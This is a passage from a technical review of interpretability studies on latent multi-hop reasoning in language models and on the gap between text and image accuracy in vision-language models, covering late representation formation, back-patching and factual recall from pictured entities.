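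Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly. We would expect the growth in layers if each hop takes up some of the available layers. The growth in data means that a model with enough layers can still fail because it has seen too few examples.

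### What current models can do

Large models have become better at latent reasoning. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out steps, on a set built from facts that models generally know. In one question, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. On the same set, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

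Meaningless extra tokens after the question raised the Gemini and Opus scores. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning mode, so some of its answers may have involved hidden steps, though its failure on four-hop questions suggests this was rare.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report newer results for open models, including large ones from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. They built chains of one to six real facts, removed chains with obvious direct links, and tested each model only on chains whose single facts it knew. With reasoning off, the three large models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, but no more than 12% of questions with four or more hops.

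The models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. In this test, Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed the chain with 16 others of the same type. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions, but accuracy fell on longer chains. Kimi scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, and the other two had fallen to chance by six hops.

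Several explanations predict this advantage. It fits late formation, because attention can fetch facts from the prompt in many layers, so the model doesn't depend on the layers that store its knowledge. It also fits a mismatch between output and input, because the bridge entity appears in the prompt as an ordinary input word, which removes the mismatch. The decline on longer chains is easier to connect with depth, since even facts in the prompt have to be joined one after another in a limited number of layers.

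Difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. In another test, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three large models could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. All the information needed is in the prompt, but the model has to follow several branches and exclude the immediate neighbours. A timetable based only on the number of hops would not predict such different scores on this task and the earlier one, since both have two hops.

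Smaller models can fail at two-hop reasoning even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt in the two-hop test listed the birth years of three people and matched each of three more people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of a person in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

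All these models found a birth year stated directly in a prompt of the same length at least 99% of the time. They had 24 to 32 layers, which should be plenty for two steps, and the task did not require them to recall any facts from memory. The failures were therefore probably not caused by too few layers or by knowledge stored too low in the network. The information might still have missed a critical window, but the test measured only answers, so it cannot rule this out. Allen-Zhu takes the result to mean that ordinary pretraining teaches this skill slowly, and recommends including multi-hop reasoning examples from early in training.

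## The same task given as text and as an image

A model may correctly count the bananas in a written list but miscount them in a picture of the same objects. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, attribute part of this gap to late formation. They found that an image's hidden states come to resemble those of an equivalent text, but mostly in high layers, after later positions in the sequence have already drawn information from the image. Copying the high-layer states into lower layers made the models more accurate. Other researchers have since found meaningful content in image states from the first layer onwards and dispute that these states form late.

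### How an image becomes tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers usually build one by connecting a text-only language model, called the backbone, to a vision encoder, a separate network that divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter then converts these vectors into the format of the backbone's token vectors. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a single matrix as the adapter and represented each image with 256 tokens.

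If v₁ to vₙ are the patch vectors, A is the adapter and e₁ to eₘ are the vectors of the question's tokens, the backbone receives the sequence

A(v₁), …, A(vₙ), e₁, …, eₘ

From here on, each image token has a position and a hidden state in every layer, and the routing rule applies to it as it does to a word.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image normally comes before the question, so its hidden states can't contain anything about what the user asks. The model computes the same image states whether the user asks how many bananas there are or what colour the bowl is, and it has to select the relevant information from them at the question's token positions.

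"Late" refers only to layers of the backbone. An image has already passed through the vision encoder's layers before it reaches the backbone, whereas a word enters the backbone as a vector that is the same in every context.

### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks, each with a written and a pictured version of the same kind of data, followed by the same question:

- **Counting:** how many objects of one type appear among seven objects.
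- **Arithmetic:** the result of a calculation with two numbers, typed or shown in black on a white image.
- **Colour ordering:** the colour of, say, the third of four objects from the left.
- **Factual recall:** an athlete's sport, a landmark's country or a musician's instrument, given a name or a photograph.
- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

They tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. The table gives accuracy on text, then on images.

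| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

Text gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The vision encoder could cause this gap even if representations form no later for images than for text. A model has to read the digits in an image of a sum or recognise the face in a photograph, and if the encoder fails to capture them, the information is missing from every layer of the backbone.

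### Comparing the circuits

To find where the processing of the two versions diverges, Nikankin and colleagues identified a circuit for each version, which is a small set of components that can do most of the task without the others. Each component is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position.

They paired each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, and measured the logit difference, LD, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual one. Activation patching would show how much LD changes when a component's output comes from the counterfactual prompt instead. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

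effect(u) ≈ |(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × average gradient of LD with respect to aᵤ|

Here aᵤ is component u's output on the original prompt, and a′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. The gradient is averaged over five points between the two inputs.

They then kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the outputs of all the others with counterfactual ones, and computed how much of the model's performance survived:

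faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

LD_full is measured on the intact model and LD_none on a model with every component replaced. The circuit for a task is the smallest set of components with faithfulness above 80%. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the components and image circuits 15%.

The overlap between the text and image circuits for the same task averaged only about 18%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means identical circuits. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the data (the list or the picture). It was 12% at the question's positions, even though the question was the same, and 38% at the final position.

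Different components can still do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components at the question's positions between the text and image circuits. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the components at the final position. But when they swapped the components at the data positions, faithfulness fell to the level of randomly chosen components.

The results for the question and the final position are more informative, because they suggest that the model handles both versions similarly once it has extracted the data. The failure at the data positions is less surprising, since components that combine the words of a list have no obvious use on patches of a photograph. A model could process the two differently without forming its representations late for either. The swaps narrow the search to the data positions but don't show that timing is the problem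 there.

### Late alignment and back-patching

The evidence on timing comes from the hidden states. For each image token, Nikankin and colleagues found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, or how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and averaged the values over the image. Similarity rose through the layers in all three models, though in Gemma 3 it was already high through most of the network. The researchers argue that similarity became high only after information from the data had moved to later positions.

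If so, copying the high-layer states into earlier layers should help. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by back-patching all the image positions at once. They copied one, three or five adjacent layers at a time and reported the best setting for each model and task. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

This test is stricter than the one Biran and colleagues used for two-hop questions, because one setting had to work for a whole task, whereas in theirs a different pair of layers could succeed on each question. But for a 28-layer model like Qwen2-VL, the procedure as described still searches 585 settings (13 source layers, 15 target layers and three widths). With so many options, the smallest gains are especially doubtful, such as Qwen2-VL's 0.6 points on colour ordering, or about 12 of 1,925 images.

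The gain also varied widely between tasks. This table shows the gain on three of them and the lead that text had over images, both in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour ordering | 0.6 of 12.6 | 4.0 (text had no lead) | 1.5 of 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 0.3 of 5.4 | 2.4 of 38.4 | 1.8 of 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 2.1 of 4.8 | 17.8 of 28.6 | 5.5 of 6.1 |

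Back-patching closed 44% to 90% of the gap on sentiment, 6% to 13% on factual recall, and about 5% on colour ordering in the two models that had a gap there. The largest gaps on colour ordering and factual recall hardly moved, which is odd if late alignment explains the gap in general. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising a pictured person or landmark may also require better processing at the question's positions. Pixtral's four-point gain on colour ordering is also odd, because this model was already better with images than with text.

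The gains extend beyond the five tasks. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma 3, again after a search over settings.

### Extra computation as a rival explanation

As with two-hop questions, back-patching might have helped only because it adds processing. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the data positions in the text prompts, which get the same extra processing but already contain text. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall, where text gained more than images in over half of the layer pairs in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3.

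The control supports their explanation, but unevenly. With text input, all three models scored at least 97% on sentiment, and two scored 99% on arithmetic, so accuracy in those cases had almost no room to improve, whatever the extra layers did. On factual recall, where text accuracy was well below 100%, the control failed in two models.

After the first back-patch, additional rounds made accuracy worse in all but one combination of model and task. This is a further hint that extra processing isn't enough, since more of it should then have kept helping. But Nikankin and colleagues think repeated patching produces states unlike any from training, which would hide any benefit of the extra processing. Frozen back-patching, which Lepori and colleagues used on ambiguous words, would be a more direct test because it keeps the repeated layers from changing the copied state.

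Some of the best source layers are also too early to fit well with late formation. In Qwen2-VL, the best settings for arithmetic and factual recall copied states from around layer 11 of 28, in the first half of the network, to layers 7 and 6, only four or five layers earlier.

### Do image states form late?

Venhoff and colleagues provide separate evidence for gradual alignment. They trained only the adapter between a vision encoder and Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model. Because the language model was unchanged, they could read the image states with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the text-only model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a few features from a large learned set, and many of these features have short written descriptions.

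In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed image states poorly and used many features, and the descriptions of the strongest features rarely matched the picture. All three measures levelled off around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image states are misaligned with the model's language features until the middle-to-late layers. Earlier studies using the logit lens had reported similar depths for this alignment, but the lens often misses information in early layers.

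Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's state at that layer pointed in a similar direction. The resulting image should look like noise if text and image states have nothing in common at that layer. But from images made at layer 1, GPT-5 identified more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons (guessing would give 25%) when told only the category. Without the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable.

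The search could have missed recognisable images, so these figures are lower bounds on how often such an image exists. However, they only cover specially constructed images. Even if one of these lines up with the word "Jupiter" at layer 1, an ordinary photograph of Jupiter may not.

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary images. They ran almost three million short descriptions of scenes through each language model and stored the words' hidden states at several layers. They interpreted each image token by finding the five stored states, from any layer, that were most similar to it. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the matching words related to the image. GPT-5's judgments matched human judgments in 84% of 1,020 test cases.

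Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were interpretable by this method, compared with 24% by the logit lens. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens overall. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, leaving the language model unchanged, this method's share was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the first. Three of the larger or more heavily trained models had shown drops at some layers, which Krojer and colleagues traced in a November 2026 update to a few stored states that matched almost everything. After they corrected for this, 50–80% of tokens were interpretable throughout.

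The standard is lenient because it also accepts a related concept or an object elsewhere in the image. But when Krojer and colleagues applied it to a model whose adapter had barely begun training, only 12% of tokens met it, so leniency explains little of the result.

They also found a probable reason for the disagreement. Image tokens in the lowest layers most resembled text states from later layers, often layer 8 or 16. Venhoff and colleagues compared image states at each layer with text features from the same layer. In low layers, those features largely describe individual words, while the image states are already more like words interpreted in context. An image state could therefore contain the right content but match its own layer's features poorly.

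This makes the similarity curves that Nikankin and colleagues reported harder to interpret, because they also compare states at the same layer. In most of the models with an unchanged language model, image states kept a similarity of 0.8 or more to their starting values through the middle layers, while text states often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In such a model, similarity between image and text could rise because the text states change while the image states stay much the same. But this can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2-VL 7B, which Nikankin and colleagues studied, because Krojer and colleagues found that the similarity of its image states to their starting values fell from 0.96 to 0.10 in the last layers.

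Even a fully interpretable image token may lack information a task needs. If every patch of a banana matches the word "banana" at layer 1, the model still has to combine those patches into a count, and that could happen in a late layer. Krojer and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the content they found affects the model's answers. Their results are good evidence against the claim that early image states are unintelligible to the language model, but they don't show whether particular information, such as the number of objects, forms early enough for the model to use it.

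### Early image states in late layers

If image states are complete from the start, later layers should work just as well with early versions of them. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Process then Retrieve* on PaliGemma 3B, an 18-layer model that represents each image with 1,024 tokens. They replaced the hidden states in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4, at either the image positions or the text positions. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the replacement.

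| Model | Early image states in last layers | Early text states in last layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

Unpatched runs of PaliGemma 3B differed by 0.07 on average, so the image patch had little effect beyond normal variation. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image states change little or not at all, while text states need the full depth of the network.

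The comparison with text is much less informative than it looks from the numbers. Unlike the image patch, the text patch covered every position after the image, including the final one, from which the model produces its output. Overwriting that position in the last layers with a state from an early layer almost inevitably destroys the answer.

The small effect of the image patch has two possible explanations. The states may have changed little between layers 2 and 17, or the last layers may no longer use them. Under the routing rule, changes at the image positions in layers 15–17 can affect the answer only through attention in the last two or three layers. If the critical window has closed by then, even a meaningless state at those positions would leave the answer about the same.

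Evidence from the same model suggests that stability isn't the full explanation. When Shanbhag and colleagues put the early image states into the middle layers instead, the divergence rose to 0.89, though it should have stayed low if early and later states were interchangeable everywhere.

The patch had the least effect in the 2B version of Qwen2-VL, and Shanbhag and colleagues infer that this model's image states are virtually identical at every depth. But Krojer and colleagues measured the states directly in the 7B version and found that they change almost completely. Unless the two sizes differ greatly, the better explanation is that the last layers mostly ignore the image positions.

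Experiments that remove the image tokens support this. In *VisiPruner* (2025), discarding them from layer 26 onwards lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, only from 61.95% to 61.91%. *HiDrop* (2026) reports almost no performance loss when removal began after layer 24, but catastrophic loss when it began in shallow or middle layers. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) attributes such results to information moving from the image tokens to the text tokens after them. In the middle and upper layers of the model it examined, 576 image tokens received only 5% of the attention.

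These results conflict with the proposal by Shanbhag and colleagues that models process the text first and retrieve the image in the final layers. They base it partly on PaliGemma 3B's attention to the image, which rises in those layers. But attention to a position doesn't guarantee that its contents affect the answer, and in their own experiment, patching the image in those layers barely changed the output.

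The length of the output also affects whether late layers still need the image. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed image tokens after different layers in models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. Fairly early removal did little harm to one-token answers, but captions approached their normal quality only when the tokens remained until later layers. A model writing a caption can attend to the image again at each new word.

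They also replaced image states with versions from earlier layers instead of removing them. Captions kept nearly the same meaning no matter how many layers separated the two versions. This is better evidence of stability than the PaliGemma experiment because it includes depths where removing the image did harm. The model was still using the image states at those depths, yet earlier versions worked almost as well. However, meaning is a coarse measure, because a caption can keep its general sense while getting a number or colour wrong.

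These findings are compatible with the gains from back-patching. An improvement of 4.6 points leaves most answers unchanged, so early and late image states may be interchangeable for most prompts but differ in ways that matter for a few.

### Information present but not used

Veikherman and colleagues studied how often a model answers wrongly even though its image states support the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They used the logit lens at every layer, on the token positions covering an object, to rank the correct attribute against the alternatives, such as "red" against other colours. A classifier combined the rankings from all the layers, and a separate probe checked whether the model had located the object. Together, the classifier and probe separated true from false descriptions with scores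 of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Among the questions a model got wrong, the probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image, which should make the evidence harder to find, and computed

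share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share undetected in the original images) / (share undetected in the noisy images)

This gives a lower bound of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound holds only if the probes find no evidence at least as often when it is absent as when the object is noisy. That might not hold if the probes rely on associations. For example, if the model represents a patch as a plate, "white" could rank highly because plates are often white, even if the model never registered this plate's colour.

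Veikherman and colleagues describe these errors as failures to use information the model has. Late formation would be one cause of such failures, since a classifier that combines all the layers also counts evidence that appears only near the last layer. When they examined the layers separately, they found that evidence had no common depth of appearance. In Qwen, evidence about material was already strong in early layers, while evidence about colour and the object's identity rose sharply near the end. If these depths are accurate, information about colour would form too late for many later positions to read it. But the depths come from the logit lens, which can show information appearing later than it does.

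In a final experiment, they increased the attention from text tokens to the object in every layer. This corrected more of the errors for which the probes had found evidence (25.2%) than of the others (12%). Stronger attention might help in low layers by making the model use information it had neglected, or in high layers by extending the critical window to information that formed late. Boosting attention in one band of layers at a time, and comparing when the evidence appears in right and wrong answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

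## Recognising a pictured object in time to recall facts about it

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in. The model may name the wrong country even though it can identify the glacier and its language-model backbone stores the fact that the glacier is in Argentina. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) treat this as a two-hop question, in which the model must identify the glacier from the picture and then recall its country. When the question names the glacier, MLPs in early layers retrieve facts about it at the positions of its name. They argue that when the glacier appears only in an image, the model doesn't recognise it until the middle layers, after the early MLPs that should have supplied "Argentina".

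### Fourteen models on text and images

The researchers took pictures from Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 factual questions that did not name the pictured entity. They asked each vision-language model to name the entity and dropped the question if the model got the name wrong, so that failures of recognition would not count as failures of recall. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions, then gave its text-only backbone the same questions with the entity's name included. Models trained on images from the start have no separate backbone, so for these the researchers compared two forms of input to the same model.

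The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
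| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |

When answering directly, 11 of the 14 models did worse with images, but the size of the drop varied widely. Four of the 11 lost only two to four points, and with 1,000 questions, some of that could be chance. The four LLaVA models, which had relatively little training on images, lost 11 to 18 points, with LLaVA-MORE falling from 41% to 23%. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% either way, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B rose from 49% to 53%.

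Building a LLaVA model also changes the backbone's weights, so the model might have forgotten some of the facts. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by giving the same model both versions of a question, again using only entities it could name. Accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 45.3% with names to 27.6% with pictures, a relative loss of 39%, compared with 37% in the table. Two versions of LLaVA-MORE lost 43% and 47%, compared with 44% in the table. The questions differ, but the similar losses suggest that forgetting explains little of the gap.

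Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, applied a stricter filter, keeping a question only if the model could name the pictured entity, could answer when the question named it, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image. Seven models then averaged 84.7% with names and 42.1% with pictures. Keeping only questions that a model can answer from the name favours the text score, but probably not by 40 points. The gap was largest for sums and products, which require no facts about the world. Accuracy was 98.7% when the question gave both numbers as text and 31.3% when one was a pictured digit. Pictures therefore seem to hinder other tasks as well as factual recall.

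### The missing recall site

To find the sublayers that correct answers depend on, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 correctly answered questions for each model. They added noise to the vectors for the entity's name or, in the vision-language models, the image. They then scored each sublayer's effect on the predictions with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate like the one Nikankin and colleagues used to find circuits.

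The text-only backbones showed the two sites found in earlier work on factual recall: early layers at the entity's name, and middle-to-late layers at the final position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B also showed both sites when given images. In LLaVA-MORE and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, only the later site was active.

This is good evidence that the LLaVA models use an image differently from a name, but it comes entirely from questions they answered correctly. The models evidently can recall some facts about pictured objects without the early site. The experiment does not show why recall without that site works for some pictures and fails for others.

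An earlier study seems to contradict this result, but the two may be compatible. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA 7B depended on MLPs in layers 1 to 4, even earlier than the layers 4 to 7 that mattered in its backbone. They corrupted the question instead of the image, because noise on LLaVA's 576 image tokens made the original answer hard to recover. For example, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", then restored the original hidden states a few layers at a time. The early layers may have mattered in their test because the model processes the misleading name there.

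### When the object's identity reaches the question

To study when models recognise a pictured object, Venhoff and colleagues paired 2,500 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with factual questions about the objects shown. They trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the class from hidden states averaged over the question's positions. In the three LLaVA models, probe accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it was high throughout.

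The probes read the question's positions, so they show when information about the object arrives there, not when it forms at the image. The glacier might be identifiable from the image states at the first layer, even if LLaVA's attention heads don't carry that information to the question until the middle of the network. The timing at the image matters because early MLPs retrieve facts about a named object at the name's positions, and the image's positions are the counterpart for a pictured object.

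The test was also easier than the benchmark. ImageNet classes are general kinds of object, and a probe could separate 50 of them without identifying a particular glacier or person. The researchers trained the probes on only 20% of the photographs, about ten per class, and tested them on the rest. GPT-4.1 had access to the class when it wrote each question, so the wording could have revealed some classes, but the poor results in LLaVA's early layers suggest that this helped the probes little.

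A gradual rise in accuracy is not a fault in itself. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) used the logit lens and found that a model's representations of objects it has a name for become more explicit from layer to layer, while its representations of unfamiliar objects do not.

Ashok and colleagues compared successes and failures within a LLaVA model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone. They made their questions multiple-choice and used the logit lens to track the probability of the letter the model eventually chose. This probability began to rise at earlier layers when the answer was right, and answers that gained most of their probability after layer 25 were often wrong. This is consistent with a delay in recognising the object. But the wrong answers also ended with lower probability, so the model may have been less sure of them. The logit lens was also used to measure when the answer emerged, not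 when the model recognised the object, which should happen earlier.

### Supplying what the backbone retrieved

Venhoff and colleagues then intervened on 100 questions for each LLaVA model, all of which the backbone had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs at the entity's name and inserted them into the same layers of the vision-language model. An image has no position that corresponds to the name, so they used gradients to find a starting position. They call this heuristic patching and compared it with two alternatives:

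- **Random patching** inserts the same MLP outputs at a randomly chosen position.
- **Back-patching** copies the model's own image states from higher layers to lower ones.

On average, heuristic patching corrected 35% of the answers, random patching 16% and back-patching 13%. The difference between random patching and back-patching is within sampling error for three sets of 100 questions. Heuristic patching's advantage is much too large to be sampling error, although the researchers reported the best of several layer ranges, which inflates it somewhat.

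Random patching is a weaker control than it sounds, because it still inserts the backbone's information about the correct glacier, only in an arbitrary place. Its 16% could mean that this information helps almost anywhere, or that any disturbance of this size sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Inserting MLP outputs for a different entity would distinguish between these explanations.

When the two models' next tokens differed, the search looked for the position where the patch would most favour the backbone's token over the vision-language model's. Because the backbone answered every question in the set correctly, the search favoured positions where the patch pushed the vision-language model toward the right answer. An unrelated entity's outputs, placed by the same search, might also have beaten random placement.

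Even without these problems, the result would support only part of the hypothesis. The MLP outputs for "Perito Moreno Glacier" may already contain "Argentina", because those MLPs retrieve such facts. Heuristic patching therefore shows that LLaVA's later layers can use a fact supplied to them, but not that LLaVA's own early MLPs would retrieve the fact if the model recognised the glacier sooner.

Back-patching comes closer to testing that, and it did no better than the random baseline. This is only weak evidence against late formation, because the choice of layers made success unlikely. In the two models with 32 layers, the researchers copied states from layers 6–16 to layers 1–11. Their probes place recognition in the middle-to-late layers, so many of the copied states probably came from before it. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, they copied states from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23,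 so even a fully formed representation of the pictured object would have been inserted after the early MLPs.

If the experiment replaced the image states at all eleven layers at once, as its description suggests, each replacement would also have erased whatever the MLPs at the image positions had just retrieved. If LLaVA identifies the object at the question's positions, where the probes found it, copying the image states would not move that information. The experiment therefore does not settle whether earlier recognition would restore recall.

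### The earlier explanation: too few layers left

Cohen and colleagues had proposed a different reason for the same gap. They suggested that the model uses so many layers to identify what is pictured that too few remain to find and output the fact. This fits well with a common mistake. When asked for the spouse, parent or child of a pictured person, models often named the pictured person instead, as if the computation had stopped after identifying them.

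Their main experiment swapped the image states of two pictures at one layer while a model was naming the subject. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model always named the inserted subject when the swap was made at or below layer 14. When the swap was made around layer 20 of 32, the model abruptly went back to naming the original. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, the change came at layers 17 and 24. These layers mark the end of the critical window. The researchers treat them as an upper limit on where the model identifies the subject, because it may have done so well before then.

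In Agarwal's experiments with written words, Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, stopped responding to similar swaps at layers 20 to 22. A window that closes at layer 20 is therefore not unusual, and a text question seems to leave about as many layers after it as a picture does. The difference is probably how much processing has been done by then. The early MLPs have had time to attach "Argentina" to a written name, so attention can carry the fact itself to the final position, whereas with a picture it may carry only the identity.

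If the problem is that too few layers remain, a deeper network should lose less accuracy. Cohen and colleagues did find a smaller loss in a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA (12 points) than in the 7-billion-parameter one (18 points), but the two models also have different backbones. In the benchmark by Venhoff and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 lost 36% of its accuracy with 40 layers and 37% with 32. The 124-billion-parameter Pixtral lost more than the 12-billion-parameter one.

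Cohen and colleagues also produced the strongest evidence against their own account. They froze the image states from an early layer up to layer 20, so the language model could not process the picture further at those positions. With the states frozen from the very start, the two LLaVA-MORE versions could still name over 30% and almost 50% of the subjects. If early identification leaves more layers for recall, the subjects that the models could still name after early freezing should show a smaller gap between text and image. Their gap was slightly larger, at about 18 points in both versions, compared with 15 and 17 for the other subjects.

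Neither explanation fits this result well. If information that identifies the subject is present from the start, the early MLPs should be able to use it, yet they apparently do not. The frozen states may contain enough detail for the model to identify the subject at later positions, but not in a form that the early MLPs can use.

### Late, or in the wrong form

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the delay to misalignment between image and word vectors. They compared the image vectors that enter three LLaVA backbones with the vectors of ordinary words and found average cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.08, meaning that their directions are nearly unrelated. They conclude that the adapter, and not just a lack of depth, causes the delay.

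But the input vectors of words may be the wrong thing to compare image states with, because early image states resemble text states from later layers. Krojer and colleagues found this pattern in all six ready-made models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5 7B, in which more than half of the image tokens were interpretable. An early MLP that responds to the raw tokens of "Perito Moreno Glacier" might not respond to a picture of it, because the picture's representation is in the format of a later layer. The early recall site would still be idle, even though the information was not late. This evidence is incomplete too, because a patch that resembles the word "glacier" may not identify which glacier it shows.

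The two explanations predict different results from moving information to a lower layer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) later tried this with better-chosen layers in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the tower by name or by picture. They measured how often the model ignored the statement and answered from memory. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B did this 2% of the time with names and 83% of the time with pictures.

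Switching off early MLPs at the image positions made Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL 7B rely much more on the false statement. This supports the claim that these two models recall facts about pictures in early layers. Attention to the false statement suppressed this recall when the object was named, but mostly not when it was pictured. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the models recognise the picture too slowly to detect the conflict. Copying image states from the upper half of the network into the first layer brought the rate of answers from memory close to the rate for names.

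On this account, it is hard to see why Gemma would recognise the tower early enough for its MLPs to recall Paris but too late to match it with the statement. A difference in form would explain both, since the picture's representation could trigger recall without resembling that of the written name. Another result suggests the same explanation. When the false statement referred to a picture instead of a name, the models accepted it more often if the question used the identical picture, but the effect was weaker with a different photograph of the same subject. The back-patching result is also ambiguous, because the rate of answers from memory would fall whether the model recognised the object sooner or the copied state no longer triggered recall.

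### Writing down the name

If the picture doesn't reach the early MLPs, a model should be able to get around the problem by writing "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking each vision-language model to describe the image, identify the entity and recall facts about it. They asked the backbones to reason in a similar way.

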